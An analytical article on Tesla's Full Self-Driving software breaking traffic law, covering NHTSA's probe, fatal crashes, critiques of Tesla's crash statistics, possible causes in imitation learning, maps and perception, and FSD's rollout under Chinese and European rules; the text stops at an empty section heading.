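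- In Pennsylvania in 2025, a train hit a Tesla that had turned onto the tracks in what Electrek calls "self-driving mode".

Brown had driven more than 40,000 miles with Tesla's driver assistance and said this was the first time FSD had let him down. Someone with that record might understandably stop expecting a mistake. His account resembles the crashes in which FSD stopped at a red light and then drove on.

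In a 2025 letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office, senators cited an NBC News investigation that found at least six owners who had crashed or nearly crashed at railroad tracks with FSD on. Electrek says NBC documented more than 40 accounts of Teslas failing at crossings, a number that presumably includes online posts. These accounts can't establish a rate, because people are much more likely to post a near miss with a train than an uneventful crossing. The failure in August happened even though Tesla had already put labelers to work on crossings to try to fix the problem.

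### Two deaths in New Jersey

NHTSA counted no deaths when it opened the investigation. Since then, Electrek has connected several fatal crashes to Tesla's driver assistance. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* explains how Electrek matches Tesla's federal crash reports with local news. Tesla redacts the crash description and software version in nearly all its reports, but leaves the town, month, time, car model and outcome visible. If only one fatal Tesla crash in that town and month fits the report, Electrek treats it as the crash reported.

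One of these crashes happened on July 6, 2025, in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey. A 2019 Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field, the driver of a Honda Civic that was turning left. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* reports that the time in Tesla's report is within three minutes of the time police gave. Tesla marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

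The public record doesn't show whether that system was FSD or Autopilot. Electrek thinks FSD is more likely because FSD responds to stop signs and basic Autopilot ignores them. But that difference could also suggest Autopilot, since a car on Autopilot will run every stop sign unless the driver brakes, whereas FSD stops at most. Electrek's better argument is that Autopilot is meant for highways, so a car at a rural intersection is more likely to have been on FSD. Electrek acknowledges that some people use Autopilot where they shouldn't.

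Tesla's report also gives the car's speed before the crash as 4 mph. Electrek compares this to a rolling stop, which would make the crash relevant to FSD's history at stop signs. But it also notes that this speed is hard to reconcile with a fatal impact and inflated airbags. The figure may come from a moment before the collision when the car was moving more slowly. Nobody outside the investigation can tell without the redacted description.

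The other New Jersey crash happened on Route 55 in Vineland. A 2021 Model Y crossed the median, struck a tree and ended up among oncoming cars. Phillip Eastman, 68, died in his SUV. Police said the driver had lost control. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged. Again, it is unclear from the record which system it was, and either is plausible on a divided highway. Sliding across a median is a loss of control, which is quite different from the complaints in which FSD chose to drive in an opposing lane.

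The software is easier to identify in a crash in Batavia, Illinois, where a Model Y turned left at an intersection and struck a pickup, killing a passenger, Maggie Espinosa. Tesla reported that its driver-assistance system was engaged during the turn. Autopilot doesn't make turns at intersections, so FSD was probably driving. The public details don't make clear whether the car broke a traffic law. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) added to the list in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

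A crash can be reported with FSD "engaged" even if the software did not cause it. The reporting rule covers any crash within 30 seconds of the system being on, and a driver can override FSD without switching it off, for example by pressing the accelerator. Federal investigators confirmed in July 2026 that a driver had done this in one fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Tesla could settle many of these questions by releasing the descriptions it redacts. It claims they are confidential business information, although Electrek found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

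### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla has said little in public about the red-light reports themselves. Its general defense is that cars on FSD crash much less often than other cars. The company publishes the number of miles driven per "major collision", and in 2026 the figures were roughly as follows, according to Electrek and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026):

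| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas on FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

On these figures, FSD goes eight times as far between major collisions as the average American driver. Reuters examined an earlier version of the comparison in May 2026, when Tesla's executives had been claiming that FSD was up to ten times safer. It found that Tesla counted its own cars' crashes only if airbags inflated, but counted other cars' crashes if a vehicle was towed, which is much more common.

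Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison, which reduced the tenfold advantage to about threefold. The same correction would reduce today's eightfold figure to somewhat less than threefold.

Benedetti did not think that FSD was three times safer, because other problems remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of almost every make have better safety equipment. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Ten of the 11 researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called it misleading marketing. The safety researcher Phil Koopman also called Tesla's report "marketing puffery" in his review, *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

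Tesla acknowledges that its US average depends on assumptions that could push it up or down. It argues that the most direct comparison is with its own cars driven manually, which send data through the same system. This is a reasonable reply to the problems of vehicle age and mismatched crash definitions. The advantage is then much smaller. Teslas travel 5.3 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving and 2.2 million when driven manually, which means 58 percent fewer major collisions per mile with the system. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its requests for regulatory exemptions, puts the reduction at 40 to 69 percent, depending on the type of road.

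Even this comparison doesn't isolate the software, because drivers decide when to turn FSD on and may switch it off when the road gets difficult. A person also supervises the whole time, so the statistics measure FSD and a human together. If FSD heads into an intersection on red and the driver brakes in time, Tesla still counts the mile as safe.

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated many of these criticisms in a letter to NHTSA on June 16, 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They added that Tesla's automatic reporting may miss some of the worst crashes, because a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends the data.

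Even with these corrections, a crash rate would not measure compliance with traffic law. In a hypothetical example, FSD runs a red light once every 100,000 miles and one in 500 of these violations causes a major collision, which works out to one such collision every 50 million miles. If the car began running red lights twice as often, Tesla's headline figure would fall only from 5.3 million miles to 4.8 million. If Tesla also reduced other major collisions by a little over a tenth, the figure would not fall at all. Speeding and rolling stops could increase even more without visibly changing it. Of the 44 opening complaints in NHTSA's file, 41 involved no crash and would not appear in Tesla's statistics.

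Tesla publishes one number that bears directly on traffic law, which is turn-signal use. Drivers generally have to signal before they turn or change lanes, and Tesla reports on its dashboard that cars on FSD signal more than manually driven Teslas do. It could publish similar figures for red lights, full stops and speed limits, at least for the signals and signs that its cars detect.

The senators asked NHTSA to make companies report traffic violations and other incidents that don't end in a crash, along with the miles their cars drive. A company could find some violations automatically, by comparing a car's speed with the posted limit. Red-light violations would be harder to find, because a car that mistakes red for green would record a lawful trip through the intersection. Tesla would need to check the video with other software or have people watch it, and it would most easily miss violations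 that the driver didn't notice either.

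## Whether copying human drivers explains the red-light and wrong-way cases

NHTSA has described what the cars in its file did, but has not said why. One possible explanation is that FSD runs red lights and uses the wrong lanes because human drivers do. The bluntest version of this view is in a polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Tesla FSD 12.5 Runs Red Lights*, which claims that drivers "intentionally have been training the car to ignore stop signals". There is little sign that anyone does this on purpose, but FSD could also learn the behavior from drivers who run red lights without intending to train it.

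### The case for copying

Human drivers commit most of the violations in NHTSA's file. They drive through lights that have just turned red, and they cross double-yellow lines to get around a parked van. They also go straight from turn-only lanes, to jump a queue or because they noticed the arrow too late. If version 12 has "basically none" of the old hand-written code, as Musk said, there may be no rule to stop the network from doing the same.

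Tesla's selection of good driving would not necessarily remove these clips. A car that enters the intersection a second after the light turns red gives a smooth ride, and a labeler looking for five-star driving could easily miss the color of the light. Tesla has also praised its software for crossing lane lines when the situation called for it.

Owners seldom complain when a car does what they would have done. The reports in NHTSA's file could therefore mostly describe strange mistakes, even if FSD learned most of its red-light violations from human drivers.

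### How often people run red lights, and when

Estimates of human red-light running vary enormously. Yang and Najm (2006), in *Analysis of Red Light Violation Data Collected from Intersections*, studied 46,997 camera citations from 11 intersections in Sacramento and collected rates from earlier studies. These are some of the rates measured before enforcement cameras were in use, with Sacramento's own for comparison:

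| Place | What counted as a violation | Violations per 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento (cameras in use) | police citation, at least 0.2 s into red, above 13 or 15 mph | 0.6–2.9 |
| Fairfax County, Virginia | more than 0.2 s into red, at least 18 or 20 mph | 2–11 |
| Oxnard, California | at least 0.4 s into red and 15 mph | 13–16 |
| Fairfax, Virginia | at least 0.4 s into red and 15 mph | 36–38 |
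| Seven Iowa communities | any crossing after the light turned red | 4.5–385 |

Sacramento's rates are low partly because only about 35 percent of the photographs led to a citation. But the Sacramento records also include the time since the light changed:

| Time since the light turned red | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 seconds | 44,294 | 94.2% |
| 2.1 to 5 seconds | 1,270 | 2.7% |
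| more than 5 seconds | 1,433 | 3.0% |

Nearly all of these drivers were trying to get through at the end of a yellow light, or misjudged it. A network that copied them would do the same, at about the same rate. FSD has driven more than eight billion miles. If that included a billion trips through traffic lights, and FSD ran red lights as often as Sacramento drivers, it would have committed between 60,000 and 290,000 violations, most of them in the first two seconds of red. A supervising driver might barely notice one of these. We can't tell from the 25 red-light reports in NHTSA's opening file whether FSD runs red lights more or less often than people do.

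A report from FHWA, the federal highway agency, cites a finding by Zimmerman and Bonneson that the median crash caused by red-light running happens about nine seconds into the red. Cross traffic is usually moving by then. If Sacramento's timing is typical, violations more than five seconds into the red are 3 percent of the total but cause at least half the crashes, so each is at least 30 times as likely to cause a crash as an earlier violation.

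We would expect the six red-light crashes that Tesla reported to include late entries whatever the cause, so they are weak evidence about the typical FSD violation. The late entries still need an explanation, because few people deliberately enter an intersection nine seconds late.

### Stopping, waiting and then going

NHTSA says that in at least some of the crashes, FSD came to a complete stop and then drove into the intersection on red. Human drivers do this much less often than they run a light that has just changed, though how much less is hard to say. Sacramento's cameras did not record cars going 15 mph or slower in through lanes, so they would have missed most drivers who started from a stop.

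The best evidence comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded people driving instrumented cars. *Identification of Factors Related to Violation Propensity* (Doerzaph and Bhagavathula, 2011) summarizes an analysis of 77 of its drivers at 168 intersections with traffic lights. Right turns made up 96 percent of the violations, and nearly all of these were by attentive drivers going less than 11 mph. So the most common red-light violation is rolling through a right turn without stopping. FSD could well copy that, and some complaints that the car "failed to stop fully" may be about it. But very few drivers deliberately wait at a red light and then go straight.

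Suppose one in 10,000 drivers waiting at a red light goes before it turns green. A policy that reproduced human behavior exactly would do the same once in 10,000 waits, or about once every three years for a car that waits at ten red lights a day. A policy that always chose the most likely action would never do it. Copying at this rate could produce a few scattered incidents across a large fleet, but it could hardly produce several at the same intersection in Joppa.

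Right turns on red might contribute less directly. In most of the United States, a driver may stop at a red light, wait for a gap and turn right. Tesla's recordings must therefore contain many cars that stop at a red light and then go while it is still red. If the network doesn't link this behavior strongly enough to turning right, the car could stop, wait for a gap and go straight, even if no driver in the recordings ever did that.

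### Misread lights and wrong maps

One owner's complaint is hard to explain as copying of human drivers. Reuters' *U.S. probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles* (2025) quotes a Houston driver who told NHTSA in 2024 that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals", so the car went through red lights and stopped at green ones. The driver said Tesla employees had seen this on a test drive.

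People sometimes run red lights but almost never stop at green ones for no reason, so a network that had only copied their bad habits would make only the first mistake. If it makes both, it is probably misreading the light or responding to one meant for another lane. The evidence is not conclusive, because training that puts extra weight on stopping can also make a car stop at green. Still, misperception explains both behaviors in the Houston complaint, while copying explains only the running of red lights.

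The timing of complaints can also help identify the cause. Futurism's *Tesla Drivers Say New Self-Driving Update Is Repeatedly Running Red Lights* describes a Reddit thread in which several owners reported the problem after an update. Human drivers did not change their habits when Tesla released the update. Tesla may have changed which recordings it trained on, but a new fault in how the software detects or responds to lights seems at least as likely. People who had seen the problem long before the update may also have joined the thread.

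A map error is another possible cause, especially for incidents at a single location. If the map connects a lane to the wrong signal, the car may detect every light correctly and still obey the wrong one. If it marks a turn-only lane as a through lane, the car may drive straight ahead without hesitating. NHTSA evidently considers such errors possible, because it asked Tesla how the software handles conflicts between the map and what the cameras see. Either error would recur at the same place until Tesla corrected it, which seems to be what happened in Joppa.

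### Learning the wrong cue

A network can also fail because it learned to predict human actions from the wrong evidence. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a simple example, in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a small light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other's shows only the road.

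Both networks predict the driver's braking well on recordings, but the first drives badly on the road. It has learned to brake when the dashboard light is on, because the two always went together in the recordings. But the light is an effect of braking, so when the network drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, and nothing triggers the braking. The second network had to learn from what was happening on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and it drives well.

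De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification. Its symptom is that a network performs worse when given more information. They tested for it in two simple simulated control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but one version also received the previous action as input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen.

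All the networks had close to zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When they acted on their own, those given the previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, a network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than one without that input, but played worse.

For driving, de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

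| Measure | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted human drivers better but drove about half as far, with about twice as many interventions and collisions. The collision counts varied widely, so their exact ratio is unreliable.

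At a traffic light, the movement of the car in the next lane might be a misleading cue. Suppose that in 98 of every 100 recorded cases, that car starts moving because the light has turned green for both lanes, and in the other two because its own lane has a green arrow. A network that relied only on that car's movement would be right in the 98 cases, but it would be wrong on every cycle at an intersection where the next lane always gets its arrow first. This could produce a cluster of violations at that intersection, even though the drivers recorded there had waited properly.

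Tesla's network can also see the light, which is a better cue, so it would probably rely on the neighboring car mainly when the signal was hard to see, for example because of glare or a truck in front. This differs somewhat from the dashboard example, since the neighbor's movement is not an effect of the car's own action. But the mistake is the same, because the network has learned something that usually accompanies the driver's reason for going instead of the reason itself.

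People also sometimes set off on red when another lane gets a green light. DriveSmartBC's *Taking the Wrong Cue*, an article on a Canadian road-safety site, describes a driver waiting first in line at a red light. The left-turn arrow turned green just as the writer's car pulled up on the other side, and the waiting driver set off and narrowly missed an oncoming car that was turning. The writer thinks the driver reacted to the arrow and the movement alongside. Research for Caltrans, California's transportation department, found that the decisions of preceding and surrounding drivers significantly affect whether someone approaching a light stops. FSD could therefore learn to follow other cars partly because people do.

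*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) attributes a related problem, inertia, to naive copying. In recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary for the next fraction of a second, so a network can learn to stay stopped because it is already stopped. This alone would make FSD wait too long at green lights. But a car that has begun to creep forward might keep going for the same reason, since recorded cars seldom stop again after pulling away from the line.

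No public experiment shows that FSD uses any of these cues. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that researchers have tried several ways to prevent such shortcut learning, such as randomly hiding the car's past motion during training. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls it an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

### Red lights run by policies that nobody taught to run them

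Some driving policies run red lights without having learned by copying people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation. The researchers inspected 110 of its traffic-light violations and estimated that about 84 percent happened while the light was changing, after the car had crossed the stop line. They suspect the cause is a mismatch in how violations were defined. Training penalized a car for touching the stop line on red, while the test simulator penalized any car not yet fully inside the intersection when the light turned red.

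*DriveZero* (2026) counts a red-light violation only in scenes where the recorded human obeyed the light, which helps separate copied violations from others. A policy that was given the state of the light still had a violation rate of 3.88 percent before the researchers added a penalty for running reds. The standard benchmark score didn't include such violations, so the policy could score well without learning to avoid them.

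### Wrong lanes and wrong-way turns

Copying explains some lane violations better than others. People often cross a double-yellow line to get around something, and a network could learn to do this a little too readily. If FSD crosses the line beside a stopped truck, it is probably doing what the recorded drivers did. If it crosses when nothing is in the way, it may have mistaken something for an obstacle or for the edge of its lane. NHTSA did not specify in its summary which of these the complaints describe.

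Drivers turning left often cut the corner and briefly enter the opposing lane. A car that copied them would do the same and then return to its own side. Drivers much less often end the turn in the opposing lanes, and hardly anyone deliberately turns onto a road past wrong-way signs. Drivers who pass them are usually confused or drunk, and clips of them should be rare and easy for a grader to reject.

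*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network could end up in the wrong place after learning from people who turned correctly. The study tested six released driving models on 269 turns in simulators built from real driving recordings. On a test that scores plans made from recorded human positions, four of the models planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully. When the six models drove the turns themselves, they completed 36 percent on average.

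Small errors in the car's direction seem to be an important cause of failed turns. The researchers took turns that three models normally completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the intersection. When the car was rotated toward the side where the model was more sensitive, each model failed between about a fifth and a third of its turns. Moving the car 5 centimeters sideways made almost no difference. In a second test, the researchers took failed turns and corrected each plan for the car's error in direction. This fixed 7 of 10 turns for one model and 9 of 19 for another. Applying the same angle in a random direction fixed none for the first model and two for the second.

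The most common failure was leaving the road, which ended 38 to 48 percent of the failed turns, depending on the simulator. The benchmark does not penalize crossing a lane marking, but on a wide street the same drift could carry a car into an opposing lane. This would be another case of covariate shift.

Driving straight on from a turn-only lane is the violation most likely to have several causes. People do it, both by mistake and to save time. A late change to the navigation route or an error in the map's lane data could also leave the car in the wrong lane. Nobody seems to have published how often people do it, so there is no human rate to compare with FSD's.

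### The same violations before version 12

FSD already had some of these problems when hand-written rules still controlled most of its driving. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) concerns FSD Beta software from before version 12. Three of the four situations it describes involve intersections: driving through a "stale" yellow light (one that has been yellow for a while); not waiting long enough at some stop signs; and changing out of a turn-only lane to continue straight, which NHTSA described as traveling straight through an intersection while in a turn-only lane.

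The recall report does not mention red lights, but Streetsblog reported in January 2022 that FSD testers had made many videos of their cars rolling through them. So copying human drivers cannot be the only reason a Tesla breaks these rules.

The cases before version 12 probably didn't all have the same cause. Tesla had deliberately programmed the car to make rolling stops until the 2022 recall, and its engineers may also have decided how late in a yellow light the car should continue. Going straight from a turn-only lane was more likely an error in the map, the route or the choice of lane than a rule someone wrote. On the form, Tesla gave the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported".

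The recall doesn't rule out copying as the cause of later violations. Tesla replaced most of the code that chose the car's path, so a car running the newer software could make the same illegal maneuver for a different reason. But if maps or lane detection caused the earlier violations and Tesla kept those components, they might still be the cause.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's driverless cars have also broken traffic law, most notably by passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus that was letting children off. The car had stopped before driving on, much like the Teslas that set off on red. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and its flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. Austin's school district then reported a series of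 similar violations, and Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025.

Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that people illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. Waymo described its Atlanta school-bus case as a problem of what the car could see, and treated the wider problem as a software fault, though an outsider could easily have blamed imitation. This shows that a violation common among people can still have another cause in a machine, but not that copying is harmless, because Waymo also uses human driving to train parts of its system.

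### Evidence that would identify the cause

For a car that stopped at a red light and then went, the main explanations predict different things:

| Cause | Signal the software detected | Human drivers in matching clips | Change that should keep the car waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied habit | red | often do the same | training on drivers who waited |
| Misread signal | green, or none | wait | a clearer view of the signal |
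| Wrong map | red, but assigned to another lane | wait | a corrected map |
| Wrong cue | red | wait | keeping the next lane still |

The vehicle logs that NHTSA requested should help with the second column. But if they show that the software detected the red light, a copied habit and a wrong cue both remain possible, because the network may not have acted on that detection.

To tell these two apart, Tesla would need recordings of people in the same situation, waiting first in line at a red light to go straight while the next lane moves off. If nobody drove off in 30,000 such waits, the true human rate would probably be below one in 10,000. Tesla could then rule out simple copying only if FSD drove off on red much more often than that. One intersection might not provide enough recordings, but Tesla could combine those from many intersections with similar layouts.

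Tesla could also test the cause directly by recreating one of the incidents in its simulator, with the light red and the neighboring car stationary. If FSD now waited, the neighbor's movement was probably the cue. If it still went, Tesla could change other factors one at a time, such as the signal's visibility and then the map. It would need to check each recreated scene, since the one Elluswamy showed in February had lost its stop sign.

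## The same software under Chinese and European traffic law

When Tesla takes FSD abroad, the law changes, but the network keeps much of what it learned from American drivers. This helps separate the causes of violations. The move abroad doesn't explain why a car runs a red light in Beijing, because American drivers also have to stop at red lights. If a car enters a Chinese bus lane at the wrong hour, however, its training may not have covered that rule.

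### Training for China without Tesla's Chinese video

On an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said that China would not let Tesla take its training video out of the country, and that the US government would not let Tesla train the software in China. Tesla therefore used simulation and publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets to show the network local signs and rules. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) reported that Tesla had been unable to train on data from its two million cars in China.

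A network can learn what a Chinese bus lane looks like from internet video, but the video is less useful for learning how to drive near one, because it usually shows only the view ahead and doesn't record how the driver steered or used the pedals.

Musk expected trouble with bus lanes in particular. "There's literally hours of the day you're allowed to be there," he said (quoted in Ionescu, 2025, *Tesla Robotaxis Encounter New Challenges in China*), and a driver who gets the hours wrong receives an automatic ticket. *Tesla Rolls Out Full Self-Driving System in China* (Zhang, 2025) adds that traffic regulations vary by city, so the car has to interpret the hours and signs correctly in each one.

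### Seven fines in one drive

Tesla released a limited version of Full Self-Driving in China on February 25, 2025, and complaints appeared almost immediately. Automotive World's *Reports of Tesla FSD errors light up Chinese social media* describes footage of a test drive that led to seven fines, which the car blogger Chen Zhen posted on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The car drove in bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and went straight on from turning lanes. Carscoops, which reports seven violations in a blogger's test, and Electrek, which reports seven tickets in a single drive, are probably describing the same drive. Carscoops adds that the car repeatedly mistook Beijing's bicycle lanes for turn lanes.

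Nobody seems to have published a count of such fines. Apart from Chen's footage, the evidence is mostly livestreams and social media posts. Car News China followed several livestreams and, according to Electrek, got the impression that drivers found the software "pretty good, but with lots of bugs". The drivers liked how naturally it drove but thought it didn't understand local rules.

Many Chinese roads have cameras, and Electrek notes that drivers there get fines automatically. A Chinese owner therefore learns of violations that an American owner might never notice, so more tickets need not mean that FSD breaks the law more often in China.

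In March 2025 Tesla paused a free trial of the software. Reuters' *Tesla says will release FSD feature in China after software approval* (2025) explains that China's industry ministry had begun requiring approval for over-the-air updates to driving software. The requirement probably slows corrections as well as new features. Tesla was also working with the Chinese technology company Baidu to improve FSD's performance.

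A year after the launch, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that owners were still sharing tickets for straddling lanes, running red lights and entering bicycle lanes, while supporters said the car drove "like a human". We can't tell whether the software had improved without the number of violations per mile for each release. Tesla does not appear to have published those numbers or a list of the problems in China that it has fixed.

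### Lawful in California, illegal in Beijing

Some of the reported violations would have been normal driving in the United States:

| Reported in China | Same maneuver in the United States | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Using a bicycle lane to turn right | required before the turn in California | missing knowledge |
| Crossing a solid white line | usually discouraged, not banned | missing knowledge |
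| Going straight on from a turn lane | illegal | a fault FSD also has at home, or an unfamiliar layout |
| Running a red light | illegal | a fault FSD also has at home, or an unfamiliar signal |

California law requires drivers turning right across a bicycle lane to move into the lane before the turn, so that they don't cut off a cyclist at the corner. A network could learn this from careful, law-abiding Californians, and the same maneuver could then lead to a fine in Beijing. Better grading of the clips in Buffalo would not have prevented this, because the clips showed driving that was legal in California.

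In these cases, the network has learned a lawful habit without learning where it stops being lawful. They are not quite inherited violations, because the recorded drivers broke no law, nor are they simple misperceptions. Training on local recordings should fix the problem fairly quickly if local drivers obey the rule.

If local drivers don't obey the law, the network will learn their violations along with the meaning of the signs. A violation that becomes rarer after training on ordinary local driving was therefore probably caused by missing knowledge, while one that becomes more common is probably copied from local drivers.

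### Rules that transfer poorly

Turning right on red shows how a habit can cross a border. Unlike most of the United States, most European countries forbid it unless a sign or separate signal allows it. Suppose 80 percent of American drivers in the recordings turn when they find a gap, no European drivers do, and 99 percent of the recordings are American. A policy that copies drivers but can't tell which continent it is on turns with probability

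$$0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0 \approx 0.79$$

If the system can detect whether it is in Europe or the United States, the probability falls to zero. It could do so from location data or from the surroundings, since traffic lights usually stand before the intersection in Europe and beyond it in the United States. Copying human drivers then works, provided that there are enough European examples.

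Other rules are harder because nothing visible from the car indicates them. In Germany and the Netherlands, a car coming from the right at an unmarked intersection generally goes first, even from a narrow side street. American recordings contain relatively few unmarked intersections, because most intersections in the US have signs or signals.

Some traffic rules also depend on the time of day. On many Dutch motorways the limit is 100 km/h from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. and higher at night. A network that used daylight as its cue would speed at 6 p.m. in December, when it is already dark, and drive too slowly at 8 p.m. in June, when it is still light. Ordinary code can easily compare the clock with the hours on the sign, but a network can do so only if it receives the time, and Tesla hasn't said whether its network does.

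The people preparing the data also have to interpret local road markings correctly. Tesla's labelers worked on clips from several countries at once, and a labeler who applied the wrong country's rule could approve an illegal maneuver without noticing.

### Two million miles of European demonstrations

Tesla had much better training data for Europe than for China. Its *Article 39* page describes "Golden Manual" driving, in which trained operators drive manually to produce high-quality training examples. They had covered 1.95 million miles, including about 202,000 in Germany and 95,000 in the Netherlands.

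At an average of 30 mph, this comes to about 65,000 hours, or 1.5 percent of what Tesla's worldwide fleet can produce in a day. Tesla would have to give these recordings extra weight for them to make much difference. But they have a big advantage over customers' recordings because a company can tell its own drivers to obey every sign.

Tesla then tested FSD on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen between June and November 2025. It had not trained the network on these routes. A test failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. Some of the results were:

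| Situation | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to trams | 1,181 | 0 | 100% |
| Bus stops | 18,749 | 8 | 99.96% |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| School zones | 652 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Staying out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this ranking. The car passed every tram test, though trams are rare in American cities, and did badly at stop signs, which look much the same and mean the same thing on both continents. The tram result may be less impressive than it looks, because Tesla may have scored each tram crossing whether or not a tram was coming. The counts come in near-exact multiples, as if every drive added the same number.

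The bus-lane failures seem to come from a lack of local knowledge. Tesla's daytime results are grouped into six blocks, which appear to correspond to the six cities. The car failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests in one block, compared with 3 of 556 in the other five combined. If each drive in that city passed the same three bus lanes, a single lane with a confusing sign could account for all 58 failures.

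Stop-sign failures were more widespread. They could be rolling stops that the network learned from people, but Tesla doesn't give the reason for each intervention. The method, like miles per intervention, would miss any rolling stop that the safety driver allowed.

The results in Europe seem much better than those from the first weeks in China, as we would expect if local demonstrations help. But the comparison is rough, because Tesla's own trained drivers did the European tests, while the Chinese reports came from customers and bloggers, and the software versions differed.

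### The Dutch approval

In Europe, an authority has to approve a driver-assistance system before customers can use it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the approval falls under R-171, a United Nations regulation for driver-assistance systems, and that other EU countries may recognize it but don't have to.

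RDW's approval depends heavily on the driver. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the car temporarily disables the system.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the agency did more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving with FSD. Tesla must report on the system's performance every month instead of the usual once a year.

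By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with no "relevant incidents", according to RDW. Judging by Tesla's collision rates for manual driving in Europe, ordinary Tesla drivers would have had about four major collisions over that distance. The record is encouraging if RDW would have counted any such collision, but RDW doesn't define "relevant". On December 1, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that there had still been no incident requiring RDW to step in. These records don't measure compliance with traffic law, because a car can break the speed limit every day without causing such an incident.

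RDW also warns that the European version is "NOT comparable" to the American one, because the software and functions differ. This makes American crash statistics weak evidence about FSD in Europe. *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026) reported researchers' criticism of the statistics Tesla had submitted. RDW then denied that Tesla had misled it. The agency says it compared European test cars running FSD with recent Teslas without it.

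### Tesla's argument against deterministic rules

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law allows new technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe. Tesla argues FSD needs this route because its network learns by imitating good human drivers. Tesla lists obeying "traffic rules and signals" among the "natural emergent properties" of that learning. The car's path comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla says makes the system incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

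As an argument about speed limits, this is weak. A regulator can check whether a car exceeded 50 km/h without knowing how the software chose its speed. Tesla can also optimize within a limit:

$$\max_{\tau}\; p(\tau \mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_t \le (1+\delta)L$$

Here $\tau$ is a possible path, $p(\tau \mid s)$ is the probability the network gives it in situation $s$, $v_t$ is the car's speed at time $t$, $L$ is the speed limit and $\delta$ is the permitted margin. The car still chooses the most probable path, but only from those that stay within the speed cap. Tesla's speed offset is already a version of $\delta$.

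The argument works better for rules that restrict how the car maneuvers. Regulations written for separate steering and lane-change functions are awkward to apply to a single network that does everything. Four of Tesla's five requested exemptions concern such rules, including those on maneuvers the car starts by itself, reminders to hold the wheel, and sideways acceleration. Only the fifth would let the car break a traffic law, by exceeding the detected speed limit to match the speed of surrounding traffic.

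Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, accepts part of Tesla's case, saying that current law doesn't fully apply to an end-to-end system and that this explains some of the exemptions. But it regards active monitoring by the driver as the main way to manage risk, and it warns that a deep-learning system may struggle in situations it wasn't trained on. If the European Commission authorizes the exemption, it must also adapt the rules so that every manufacturer can use the technology. Traficom expects the rule change to take about two years.

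### Objections to speeding

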